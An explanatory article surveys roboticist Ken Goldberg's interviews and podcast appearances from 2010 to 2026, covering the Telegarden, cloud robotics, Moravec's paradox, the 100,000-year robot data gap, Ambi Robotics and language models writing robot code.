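# Ken Goldberg's interviews and podcast appearances on robots and AI

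## Who is Ken Goldberg, and where has he spoken about robots and AI?

Ken Goldberg is an American roboticist and artist who holds the William S. Floyd Jr. Distinguished Chair in Engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of his research is on manipulation, or how robots pick up, move and work on objects. The timeline of his 90-minute conversation on the *Armchair Expert Show* runs from his birth in Nigeria through Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the University of Pennsylvania and Edinburgh to Berkeley. Scallan (2026) introduced him in *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* as a newly elected member of the US National Academy of Engineering. The Whitney Biennial in New York and the Pompidou Center in Paris have shown his art, according to Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015).

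Goldberg is also co-founder and chief scientist of two robotics startups, Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics. Ambi builds machines that sort packages in warehouses. Alcantara, who interviewed the company's co-founder Jeff Mahler for the podcast *The Edge*, names Stephen McKinley, David Gealy and Matt Matl as the other founders. In A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), an episode of the automation trade association's podcast *Automated*, Goldberg says the company started in 2018 and that its method came from Mahler's doctoral work at Berkeley. By the time of the episode, its robots had sorted 100 million packages. Ambi is relevant to the interviews because its business follows the approach Goldberg argues for in them, which is that robots should first do one narrow job well enough to sell and gather data while they work.

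### The Telegarden

The Telegarden, one of Goldberg's early artworks, comes up often in his interviews. It went online in June 1995 and consisted of a bed of living plants and an industrial robot arm. People anywhere in the world could control the arm through a web page to plant seeds and water them. Goldberg directed the project with the artist Joseph Santarromana, and five others worked on the team.

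Goldberg and Santarromana (1995) presented *The Tele-Garden* at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. Anyone could look at the garden, but only people who gave their email address to the other members could plant and water. Logs recorded what everybody did so that the members could keep order among themselves. Some of the team had earlier put a robot online that let visitors dig in a sand-filled archaeological site. The two artists thought of that as hunting and gathering, which was how they thought people used the early internet, whereas a garden needed somebody to come back to it.

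In *The TeleGarden*, Goldberg (1996) counted visits from more than 100,000 separate computers by mid-April 1996, about 5,000 requests a day to move the robot, and over 7,500 registered members. A small group of members visited daily to talk in an online "village square". The garden then moved to the Ars Electronica Center, a museum in Linz, Austria, which exhibited it from 1996 to 2004. According to Ars Electronica's *Throwback*, membership passed ten thousand, hackers attacked the robot (sometimes successfully), members helped fend them off, and gardeners from all over Europe met several times in Linz.

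Web cameras already existed, and letting people move things remotely seemed a small further step to Goldberg. In a profile that Boing Boing (2005) quoted, he recalled that once a person could trigger a camera remotely, "it wasn't too hard to move something". Letting strangers operate a robot was unusual, because robots were expensive and normally only professionals got to touch them. His speakers' agency now credits him with the first robot on the internet (Harry Walker Agency, *Ken Goldberg*), though an agency has every reason to put such a claim strongly.

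In an interview with The New York Times (2014), Goldberg said that he had not appreciated at the time how social the garden was. Visitors could have planted on top of each other's seeds or drowned a stranger's plant, but mostly they didn't, and they watered for one another during vacations. He wondered whether that was simply because it was a garden. Pictures on a web page are easy to fake, and a student asked how to know there was a garden there at all. Goldberg thought this question mattered more, and his answer was that we don't know. He used the term "tele-epistemology" for the study of how anyone can know that things seen or done through a distant robot are real.

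### From telepresence to humanoids

The first interview below is about that same experience of acting at a distance. In 2010 Erico Guizzo of IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, asked Goldberg why anyone would want to extend themselves physically to faraway places when they had the telephone and Skype. Boing Boing reprinted the answer. Goldberg first said that people enjoy pressing a button here and making something happen over there, which is why they love their television and garage remotes. He also traced the history of remote control from the radio-controlled boat that Nikola Tesla demonstrated in New York in 1898, through the remotely operated arms that handled radioactive material after the Second World War, to robots for space, the deep sea and bomb disposal.

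In Goldberg's account, a bomb-disposal robot works on an object, while a telepresence robot connects two people and is meant to make them feel closer to each other. A telephone is meant to do the same but leaves the caller passive. With a robot, the caller can move around and explore, which gives them what Goldberg called a sense of agency and more room for spontaneity and discovery. He supported this argument about what people enjoy with examples but no measurements. The conversation also covered androids and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, and it reappeared in an IEEE journal as Guizzo (2011), in *Telerobots*. In a video interview with Harry Kreisler of Berkeley, published by Guernica, Goldberg discussed some of the same topics, as well as military drones and WikiLeaks.

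Four years later, in October 2014, Quentin Hardy interviewed him about cloud robotics for The New York Times, not long after Google had bought eight robotics companies in about a year. Goldberg explained that a robot, long thought of as a self-contained machine with its own processor, can be lightweight if it connects to the cloud, where remote computers do the calculation and hold the memory. Those computers can also combine what different robots learn, so he said a fleet of 10,000 could learn in an hour what takes a single robot 10,000 hours. His example was Google's self-driving cars, each of which sent back what it found out about roads and conditions for the others to use. He credited the term to the roboticist James Kuffner, who coined it in 2010, and distinguished the idea from the Telegarden, where people had controlled a robot over the network but the computing had not moved to the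 network.

Adding up robots' hours is a simplification, as Goldberg himself said. It works only if one robot's hours are useful to another, which is easier to arrange for cars on the same roads than for hands of different designs. But he still added up the hours of many machines when he talked about Ambi's robots in 2025.

Much of the rest of that interview was about the uses and dangers of robots. Goldberg hoped for robots that would suture wounds, find a vein in an Ebola patient without exposing a nurse, or pick up clutter before an elderly person tripped on it. He worried about armed drones, and that a hacked household robot could reveal the layout of a home and where the valuables were. He did not believe that anyone could program a robot to behave ethically, because an ethical conflict is an exception with no single answer, so people would still have to oversee the machines. Hardy finished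 by asking what robots would never be able to do. Goldberg replied that they would get more dexterous but would not tell jokes, do research or be creative. By 2025 he had withdrawn the part about creativity but was still waiting for a good joke.

In January 2015 Goldberg went to Davos, where the World Economic Forum held a debate about whether machines would make better decisions than people. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had recently voiced fears about AI, and much of the talk was about the singularity, a supposed point at which machines surpass people and progress escapes human control. Goldberg told Audrow Nash in Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let’s talk Multiplicity* (2015) that most roboticists thought this was nonsense, and he offered "multiplicity", groups of people and machines working together, as a better idea. Also in January 2015, Nautilus published an interview filmed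 in his lab, which covered creativity, the singularity and surgical robots. Three years later WIRED published an article about multiplicity, and IEEE RAS's *RAS Member Ken Goldberg featured in WIRED* quotes him there as insisting that it "is not science fiction".

The Robohub interview also includes Moravec's paradox, the idea Goldberg has repeated most consistently since. Named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, it is the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for robots, and the reverse. In 2015, Goldberg's examples were precision spot welding, which robots do well, and clearing the dinner table, which they do not. He still used similar examples of hard tasks in 2024 (cleaning up after a dinner party) and 2025 (cleaning up after a meal).

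By 2020, Goldberg's interviews focused mainly on the paradox as it applies to grasping. In *The Third Wave of Robotic Learning with Ken Goldberg* (March 23, 2020), an episode of the machine-learning podcast TWIML AI, he discussed three kinds of uncertainty that a robot faces when it reaches for an object. The first is perception, since the robot can only estimate the object's location and shape. The second is control, because the arm does not go exactly where its program sends it. The third is the physics of contact, where small unknowns such as friction determine whether the object slips. He and the host also discussed how much physics a learning robot needs, with reference to his Berkeley colleagues Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. The pandemic was just beginning, and the uses they considered included telemedicine, robotic Covid-19 testing and farming.

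Language models then changed interviewers' questions. TechCrunch asked Goldberg and Abbeel about generative AI in 2023, and CITRIS's *Abbeel, Goldberg discuss rise of generative AI with TechCrunch* summarises their answers. Goldberg said the core idea was the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, because it works on sequences and becomes very good at predicting the next item. Abbeel added that robot planning had always required somebody to describe the world in logical statements, and that language models seemed to do this for them, which many people had not expected.

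A year later, Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him at length about why robots had not kept up, for 80,000 Hours, a podcast about the world's most pressing problems. Interest in humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people and usually with legs, arms and hands, was surging, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just appeared on stage among nine of them. Goldberg said he felt something of a professional responsibility to add realism. He has continued to do so on both general-interest and technical shows. CITRIS's *Goldberg comments on potential of AI and robotics* records a similar warning on NPR's *Short Wave*, that robots will not become a "science fiction dream overnight". *Can Robots Get a Grip?* (2025), an episode of *People I (Mostly) Admire*, was about teaching machines to do what humans find trivial. In The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025), Goldberg agreed with the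 complaint that robotics has "lost its way".

Goldberg now discusses the shortage of robot training data in nearly all of these appearances, and it gave Goldberg and Euchner (2026) its title, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. The shortage has also brought him back to the subject of remote control. Companies now record training data through teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. People work in shifts, moving a robot like a puppet through chores such as folding laundry. Goldberg praised remote control in 2010 for what it gives the operator, but the operator's role in these newer projects is to give the robot something to learn from.

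### The main appearances

| Date | Outlet | Interviewer | Main subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | IEEE Spectrum | Erico Guizzo | Telepresence and why people want to act at a distance | Boing Boing |
| October 25, 2014 | The New York Times | Quentin Hardy | Cloud robotics | The New York Times |
| January 20, 2015 | Nautilus (video) | – | Creativity and the singularity | Nautilus |
| February 23, 2015 | Robohub | Audrow Nash | The Davos debate, singularity and multiplicity | Robohub |
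| 2018 | WIRED (article) | Matt Simon | Multiplicity | IEEE RAS |
| March 23, 2020 | TWIML | Sam Charrington | Grasping under uncertainty | TWIML AI |
| 2023 | TechCrunch | Brian Heater | Generative AI in robotics | CITRIS |
| 2024 | 80,000 Hours | Luisa Rodriguez | Humanoids, manipulation and hype | 80,000 Hours |
| January 9, 2025 | Armchair Expert | Dax Shepard and Monica Padman | His life, grasping, fears about robots | *Armchair Expert Show* |
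| March 29, 2025 | People I (Mostly) Admire | Steven Levitt | Why trivial tasks are hard for robots | *Can Robots Get a Grip?* |
| November 12, 2025 | Automated | Brian Heater | Dexterity, robot data, Ambi Robotics | A3 |
| December 23, 2025 | Infinite Tech | Preston Pysh | Timelines, touch and dexterity | The Investor's Podcast |
| January 20, 2026 | Research-Technology Management | Jim Euchner | The data gap | Goldberg and Euchner |
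| September 1, 2026 | AIhub | Ella Scallan | Older and newer methods in robotics, art | Scallan |

Quotations from the podcasts need some care. The Investor's Podcast warns readers that its transcript is AI-generated, and the one A3 published appears to be as well. Moravec's paradox appears as "more of X paradox", the image collection ImageNet as "image debt", and ChatGPT, at one point, as "Judge GPT".

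The date of that *Automated* episode is also misleading. It appeared in November 2025, but the conversation almost certainly took place that spring. Heater mentions watching Goldberg's talk at GTC, Nvidia's conference, "last night", and Goldberg mentions a product coming out "this spring" and a paper his students will present in May. His figures for the amount of robot data are therefore about half a year older than they look, and his bet that humanoids will not be in homes within two years runs until spring 2027.

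## Why does he say robots struggle with what people find easy?

On 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez asked Goldberg whether he accepted a common explanation of Moravec's paradox, that natural selection has had far longer to work on movement and depth perception than on language, so language seems hard to us only because it is new. Goldberg answered "yes and no". He called the paradox itself undeniable and said it had held for 35 years. He agreed that evolution had given people the reflexes and senses for everyday physical tasks, but his own explanation was the size of the problem.

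The two explanations are compatible. Evolution may well be why people find a task easy, but an engineer still has to work out what makes it hard for a machine.

Robots also struggle with fewer things now than when Moravec drew up his list. Moravec ran a mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. According to *Marketing's Paradox*, an A3 newsletter article for which Goldberg answered questions by email, Moravec noticed that computers mastered chess and checkers far more easily than mobility or perception. Goldberg told the newsletter that robots are now very good at mobility. The version of the paradox he calls undeniable is therefore narrower than the original and is mostly about manipulation.

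### Counting dimensions

Goldberg starts his explanation with degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways an object, arm or hand can move. An object in space has six, three for its position and three for its orientation, so a robot arm needs at least six joints to reach any point at any angle. A hand with fingers has perhaps 20. A system's state space, the set of all situations it can be in, grows exponentially with its degrees of freedom.

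As a rough illustration, suppose each joint can take only ten positions. Six joints then have one million (10⁶) possible arrangements, and 20 joints have 10²⁰. A computer that checked a million arrangements a second would need one second for the six joints and about three million years for the 20.

Goldberg told Rodriguez that language is one-dimensional because it is a string of words from a working vocabulary of about 20,000. Those words can be combined in a vast number of ways, but there are far more possible motions. On A3's podcast, he placed images between language and motion, describing them as two-dimensional, and admitted that he was oversimplifying.

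Goldberg's comparison between language and the hand is a little flawed. Ten words picked freely from 20,000 can form about 10⁴³ different strings, far more than the 10²⁰ arrangements of the hand. The hand has more possibilities only if we count sequences for it too, since ten arrangements in a row give 10²⁰⁰. His conclusion still holds, but because each step of a motion offers far more choices than the next word does.

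He also offered Rodriguez a "glimmer of hope" that the real problem may be much smaller. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image into a very short code and then rebuild the image from it. A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits uncompressed, and Goldberg said autoencoders could get images down to 100 or 200 bits. They can do this because real images have a lot of structure, whereas most possible arrangements of pixels are just noise. Robot motions may have similar structure, and a robot that could exploit it would have far fewer possibilities to learn. He pointed to the human brain as proof that manipulation is possible, but he didn't know when anyone would find such a compact description of robot motions. If he is right about this, the number of joints only sets an upper limit on how hard a task is.

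### A chart of tasks

Dimension is one axis of the chart that Goldberg and Rodriguez worked out during the interview. The second is fault tolerance, or how large an error can be before the task's result is unacceptable. Goldberg then added a third, the difficulty of perceiving the scene, but did not rate it for drones or walking robots.

| Task | Degrees of freedom | Fault tolerance | Perception |
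|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone | Low (six) | High, short of a collision | – |
| Walking on four legs | Fairly low | Fairly high | – |
| Sorting parcels | Somewhat higher | High | Easier: opaque objects, usually with flat surfaces |
| Clearing a table | High | Low, because glasses break | Hard: transparent and shiny objects |
| Surgery | Very high | Very low | Very hard: blood, wet tissue, a moving body |

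Dropping about 1% of parcels is acceptable in a warehouse. In a home, whether a drop matters depends on the object. A robot that drops a toy can pick it up again, but on A3's podcast Goldberg imagined one spilling a tray of hot soup on him. He was not impressed by robots that pick up an egg, because eggs resist squeezing very well. Cracking an egg and getting the yolk out as a chef does is much harder, because an error of one millimeter at the point of contact often determines whether the robot holds something or drops it.

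The chart helps explain why robots did backflips before they buttoned shirts. A drone touches nothing in normal flight. A legged robot touches the ground, but a step that works on one arrangement of pebbles usually works on a slightly different one, so the robot doesn't have to learn every case. Small differences matter much more with buttons and laces. On The Investor's Podcast, Goldberg explained that a shoelace and the fingertip holding it both deform, and that nobody knows how to simulate this accurately. People notice when the lace starts to slip, using roughly 15,000 sensors in each hand, and Goldberg said "no robot can do that".

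He added that driving is much easier than manipulation because a driver tries not to touch anything, while a robot that manipulates objects has to touch them. But driving leaves little room for error. A small mistake can take the car over a cliff or into a stroller, and a rare patch of glare can blind its cameras. This low tolerance for error made driving slow to automate, but robotaxis are now in wide use, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot capabilities from early 2026.

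The number of dimensions explains much less about walking. A robot dog typically has 12 motors in its legs, and a humanoid usually has more than 20 joints in its body, about as many as the hand that Goldberg finds daunting. Yet humanoids have learned backflips in simulation. Goldberg gave a better reason on A3's podcast when he said that simulation works very well for flying and for legs, but so far not for manipulation, even for something as simple as turning a pen in the fingers. Epoch AI similarly explains that a robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass, and that walking involves fewer contact forces to get right.

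Goldberg says that simulation works fairly well for picking things out of a bin, because the robot mostly needs to know the shapes of the object and the gripper. How well simulation works for a task seems to depend more on how accurately it must model contact and how serious an error would be than on how many joints the robot has.

### The pencil that no model can predict

Goldberg had already discussed the three sources of error, in control, perception and physics, in his 2020 conversation about grasping, and he gave Rodriguez examples of each. Control errors come from gears, friction and cables that stretch, and deep learning can now correct some of them. Perception can fail because the light changes during the day. His lab would get something working, but the robot would fail when a sponsor visited that afternoon.

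To illustrate the problem with physics, Goldberg asked listeners to put a pencil on a table and push it forward with one finger. It moves a little and then rotates away. Which way it turns depends on microscopic details of the two surfaces, which nobody can see because they are underneath the pencil. The friction formula taught in school is only a rough approximation. In an earlier TED talk, *Why Don't We Have Better Robots Yet?*, he made the same point with a bottle, which ends up somewhere different each time even though a robot pushes it in exactly the same way. A single grain of sand underneath is enough to change the result. He added that the path of an asteroid a million miles away is much easier to predict than the movement of something a robot is trying to grasp.

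Rodriguez wasn't convinced at first, since she could predict fairly well what a pencil would do. Goldberg replied that nobody, and "no model in the universe", could predict exactly where it would go. He also called the problem undecidable, which is not quite the right word. In computer science, an undecidable problem is one that no algorithm can solve even with complete information, whereas here the information is missing. A model could still give a range of likely outcomes, and a robot with a camera could watch the pencil and correct its push as the pencil moved.

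People have the same limitation as robots and still pick up pencils all day, so the pencil doesn't show that any task is beyond robots, and Goldberg doesn't say it does. People use what roboticists call caging, which means placing the fingers around an object so that it can move but not escape. When the fingers close, the object has nowhere else to go and generally ends up in the hand. Goldberg compares this to a funnel, which gets rice into a narrow jar without anyone having to predict the path of a single grain. He thinks the secret to robotics is finding more general funnels of this kind, actions that succeed despite the errors.

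### Simple grippers

Goldberg prefers a gripper with two flat fingers, or even a suction cup, to a five-fingered hand. A five-fingered hand cost about $100,000 in 2024. Its cables stretch and don't return to quite the same position, all its joints need accurate control, and every ounce it weighs is an ounce less that the arm can lift. By December 2025 he thought the hardware had improved a great deal, but the ability to control it was still missing. He said on The Investor's Podcast that companies in China were making about a hundred different hands, some with 22 degrees of freedom and almost identical in appearance to human ones.

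His favorite evidence comes from surgery. Surgeons do very delicate work through simple grippers on remotely controlled arms. For many years these tools gave them no sense of touch, so they judged the forces by watching the tissue deform. Goldberg takes this as a sign that robots might manage with cameras. He also points out that half the world eats with chopsticks. Both examples show that two simple fingers are mechanically good enough, but in both a person is in control, so neither shows that a robot could do the same.

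Warehouses offer a more direct test. Goldberg said in the same interview that it would be a long time before a humanoid with hands came close to the efficiency of suction cups at sorting packages. Epoch AI describes an uncut one-hour demonstration in which a humanoid made by the company Figure handled packages with 95% accuracy, about four times slower than an average worker. Figure's robots have since run for much longer, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that uses suction cups to unload trailers, now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Unloading is simpler than sorting, so the two aren't directly comparable, but so far the simple grippers are well ahead in commercial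 use.

### What robots could do by December 2026

Laundry is Goldberg's best-measured household example. In the TED talk, he said earlier research robots managed three to six folds an hour, and showed his lab's faster robot, which flung the fabric out with two arms. In autumn 2025 he told the A3 newsletter towel folding was another glimmer of hope, and contrasted it with tying a shoe, putting keys on a keychain, peeling an orange and buttoning a shirt.

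The French startup Gobano Robotics has since put a towel-folding robot with pincers to work in an industrial laundry, as DeGeurin described in *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026). Clothes are harder to fold because they vary so much. The startup Sunday tested its home robot, Memo, in homes where it had not trained. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the company counted an attempt as a success only if Memo folded and stacked the garment without help.

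| Task | Robot | Success rate | Speed | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Gobano | 99.5% | 68% of a worker's output | 18-hour shift, white towels only | DeGeurin |
| Napkins | DYNA | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed | 24 hours, more than 850 napkins | Epoch AI |
| Jeans and other harder clothes | Physical Intelligence | 75% (95% for T-shirts and shorts) | Jeans at least 10 times slower than a person | Shirts must already be buttoned | Epoch AI |
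| Everyday clothes | Sunday | 99.1% | Median of 2 min 13 s per garment | 785 attempts, no socks or underwear | Sunday |
| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance | 83% | About 5 times slower than a person | No transfer to other shoes shown | Epoch AI |

In fall 2026 Sunday put Memo into 20 homes. The Chinese technology reporter 周 (2026) writes in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that it folded 1,860 garments over 121 sessions with no hardware failures. Memo worked without a remote operator for 99.8% of its working time. This figure measures independence, so it can't be compared with the success rates in the table, but it matters because some home robots are still controlled by a person in a headset. At the speed Sunday measured in July, an average session of 15 garments would take a little over half an hour. That is slow for a person but several times faster than the research robots in Goldberg's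 talk.

These results don't fit one part of his explanation well. He has called deformation a key obstacle, and cloth deforms in endless ways, yet folding it was among the first household jobs that robots learned to do reliably. A better explanation is that folding tolerates mistakes. In 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, the roboticist Ayanna Howard points out that dropping a garment usually doesn't damage it. The robot can try again, as both Gobano's and Sunday's robots do.

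Robots are less advanced at clearing up after a meal, where a mistake can break something. Figure's humanoid has loaded glasses, bowls and plates into a dishwasher about 40% slower than a person, but it did not load small cutlery and has not been shown doing this in an unfamiliar kitchen. When Epoch AI did its review, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish.

Robots can now handle shoelaces, but slowly. Google DeepMind has shown a robot lacing shoes about four times slower than a person, while ByteDance has shown a robot only threading the lace through the eyelets, not tying the knot. Physical Intelligence's robot can turn a key in a lock about five times slower than a person, though it averaged only 52% across the set of difficult tasks that included it.

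Buttoning a shirt is still a good example of Goldberg's point. He told The Investor's Podcast that "you'll never see a demo" of a robot doing it, but then said his own lab was working on it, so by "never" he probably meant the "long time" he gave the A3 newsletter. Neither Epoch AI's review nor Sunday's test includes a robot fastening a button. Sunday has shown Memo closing a zipper, but without giving a success rate. A zipper is probably easier because the track guides the slider once it's on, much like one of Goldberg's funnels, while a button has to go through a loose hole barely wider than itself.

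## Does he think more data will give us general-purpose robots, and when?

Goldberg thinks more data will eventually give us general-purpose robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, he accepts the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that AI systems that learn from large amounts of data have overtaken even the best methods experts designed by hand. Goldberg expects the same to happen in robotics, but he is much less sure when, because most of the data doesn't exist yet.

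### How he gets to 100,000 years

The idea for the calculation came from Kevin Black, a researcher at the startup Physical Intelligence, who posted it on X in November 2024. Goldberg credits him, although A3's transcript calls him Michael Black. Black measured both kinds of data in hours, counting the time people had spent operating robots and the time a person would need to read the language models' training text.

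On A3's podcast, Goldberg said that Google and several universities, including his own, had collected about 3,000 hours of robot data together, and that Physical Intelligence had then collected 10,000. He put the training data of one of the largest models at 1.2 billion hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the sums are:

- Robot data: 10,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 years
- Reading: 1,200,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 137,000 years

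Goldberg gave the second figure as 120,000 years, apparently because he treated 10,000 hours as one year. He usually rounds it to 100,000. On The Investor's Podcast he added the reading speed, 238 words a minute. At that speed, 1.2 billion hours comes to about 17 trillion words. His figure also assumes reading day and night. Somebody who read for eight hours a day would need about 410,000 years.

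An hour of reading and an hour of operating a robot may not be comparable. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, which fit into a very small file, while an hour of robot data includes video and the position of every motor throughout. If we assume one gigabyte an hour, 10,000 hours of robot data take up 10 terabytes, while 17 trillion words take up roughly 100. Measured in bytes, the gap is only about tenfold. But this probably understates the problem, since consecutive video frames are nearly identical and the robot may be repeating a task it has already done many times, such as folding the same towel.

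Neither measure shows how much data a robot needs. Developers of language models found that much of their raw material was useless. Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that removing text such as repeated passages and cookie notices cut one collection of web pages from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Children learn to dress themselves within a few years, although evolution gives them a head start that robots don't have.

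Goldberg called the comparison "somewhat naive" on A3's podcast and told The Investor's Podcast that he was exaggerating to make a point. He was less careful in his editorial, where he wrote that a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years at current rates of data collection. That rate will rise if companies build more robots. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years.

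By September 2026, Goldberg was telling Scallan that robotics had 10 to 100 years of data. This reduces the ratio from about 100,000 to one to between 1,000 and 10,000 to one. He still calls it the 100,000-year gap, which is about right as a difference in years but obscures the drop in the ratio. Some of the change may come from what he counts. Ambi Robotics alone had 22 years of data in early 2025, when Goldberg was putting the largest dataset at about one year, so comparing his two estimates doesn't show how fast robot data is growing.

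### Four ways to get more data

Goldberg lists four sources of data, which are simulation, video, teleoperation and robots already at work. Simulation is the cheapest, but he considers it unreliable for most manipulation.

In his editorial, Goldberg says YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill a third of the gap if all of it were useful. Most of it presumably doesn't show people handling things, though. On A3's podcast he spoke of "millions of hours" that do, and ten million hours would be about 1,100 years. The images are also flat, so a computer has to work out how the fingers moved in three dimensions and then how a robot with a different hand could do the same. Video doesn't show forces at all. Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to solve these technical problems in the foreseeable future.

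Teleoperation avoids these problems because the robot records its own movements, but a person has to guide every one of them. Recording 1.2 billion hours would take 600,000 people a year of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the labor would cost $24 billion, not including the robots. The largest technology companies could afford that.

Variety in robot data may be harder to get than quantity. In June 2026 Goldberg gave a plenary talk at ICRA, a major robotics conference, and Leiphone published an edited Chinese version, *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* He discussed Open X-Embodiment, a shared robot dataset whose paper he co-wrote with about 150 others. The dataset covers 160,000 tasks, but the most common words in their descriptions are "pick", "move" and "push". He said most of the tasks amount to picking up one object and putting it on another.

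Goldberg prefers the fourth source. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and most of the robots repeat exactly the same motion. He wants robots that do the same task with varying objects, so that the data from their work improves them and helps them learn related tasks. He calls this a data flywheel, and his main example is his own company.

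### From Dex-Net to Ambi Robotics

Jeff Mahler's doctoral work on Dex-Net, a system for picking objects out of a bin, led to Ambi. The group collected 10,000 digital models of objects and generated more than six million example grasps on them. They added noise to the examples and trained a neural network to choose where to grasp. It worked so well that Goldberg invited visitors to drop in their car keys, joking that the lab would keep the car if the robot got the keys out, and the robot always succeeded.

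Goldberg acknowledges that this was a success for data, and specifically for simulation. But a useful machine also needed calibrated cameras and arms, fast motion planning, suitable suction cups, good lighting and a scale under the bin to detect when an object had left it. The lab had tested toys, household objects and strange 3D-printed shapes, but never really bags, which are extremely common in e-commerce. A loose bag folds, and if the suction cup lands on a fold, the fold opens when the robot lifts the bag, and the bag drops. Ambi had to adapt its system to real bags after it went into business.

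Ambi records every pick, originally so that its staff could spot a worn suction cup or a bumped camera. Over four years, its machines sorted 100 million packages and produced 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. Goldberg said on A3's podcast that Ambi had used 1% of the data to train a new model, and that this model already picked more accurately than the older one trained in simulation.

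It is less clear whether data from one task helps robots learn another, which is the next step of the flywheel. Ambi's second product stacks boxes on pallets, and Goldberg says it leaves 30% less empty space than a competing system. He presents stacking as a related skill that grew out of the sorting data. That data helped with modeling the packages, but the stacking strategy came from reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in simulation. The 22 years of data on lifting parcels with suction cups would probably be of little help in teaching a robot a task like buttoning a shirt.

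As Ambi's co-founder, Goldberg also has a commercial interest in this argument. The company benefits if customers and investors believe that building machines that do one job well is the way to get to general-purpose robots. His editorial names Ambi as one of its two examples of the approach and states his role at the company. His interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make him wrong.

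### The case for old-fashioned engineering

Ambi's machines combine learning with what Goldberg calls good old-fashioned engineering, by which he means methods based on geometry and physics. Examples are Kalman filters, which estimate an object's position from noisy measurements, and controllers that keep correcting a motor's errors. Engineers divide the system into modules so they can test each one and replace it when a better one comes along. He contrasts this with vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in images and instructions and output robot movements directly. These models are hard to inspect and may need new data when the surroundings change, whereas a geometric method that works on one side of a table also works on the other.

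His evidence from outside Ambi is self-driving cars. In the Vienna talk he estimated that Tesla had data from about nine billion miles of driving, some 50 times as much as Waymo, yet Waymo often did better on measures such as how often a person has to take over. Friends at Waymo had told him their system still contained a lot of traditional engineering. The company with the most data therefore doesn't always do best, but engineering may not be the reason, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Goldberg mentioned this objection, and on The Investor's Podcast he had said that going without lidar limited Tesla's system.

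In May 2025, Goldberg organized and moderated a debate at ICRA in Atlanta on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarized the debate and appeared in *Science Robotics* on the same day as his editorial. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus, who spoke for the data side, argued that clean physical models fail outside controlled environments and that none can capture a task like folding laundry. Russ Tedrake, on the same side, described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples. As the training data grew, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

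Rus's group also collects data from volunteers who cook while wearing sensors that record their joint movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. This method doesn't fit neatly into Goldberg's list. It supplies some of the information about touch that video lacks, without anyone having to operate a robot.

On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", and Aude Billard pointed out that real-world robot data is scarce. Animesh Garg favored combining the two approaches, which is close to Goldberg's view. Vedder is more confident about data than any of them. He expects robots to follow the same path as language models, first imitating huge numbers of examples and then practicing in simulation. Goldberg distrusts simulation for manipulation, so their disagreement depends heavily on how good simulators become.

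### Letting a language model write the program

Goldberg sees a split between older roboticists who trust models and younger ones who trust learning, and in 2026 he proposed a way to join the two camps. Smith (2026), in *Watch the ICRA keynote and plenary talks*, lists Goldberg's Vienna talk as "A Tale of Two Cultures: Can Agentic Coding Close the Gap?" The title borrows from C. P. Snow's 1959 lecture about a similar split between scientists and humanists who don't talk to each other.

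He told Scallan that his student Max Fu had brought him a possible answer in late 2025: code as policy, in which a language model writes the program that controls a robot. The idea dates from 2022, but language models have become much better at programming since. The code calls existing modules to find an object, choose a grasp and plan a path, so the model doesn't have to learn how to move an arm. This avoids part of the data gap, because the internet has plenty of code to learn from.

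*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the paper Goldberg cites, tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. For comparison, seven of the paper's authors wrote their own programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched them at the first attempt. The models did better with convenient high-level commands that people had written and worse when they had to build everything from basic functions, so some of the earlier success of code as policy had come from the people who designed the commands.

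Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, which can check the result and try again. A second model describes in words what has changed in the scene, which worked better than giving the programming model the images. CaP-Agent0 also reuses functions from earlier successful programs and combines several draft programs into one. It equaled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, though those programs had only one attempt. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since.

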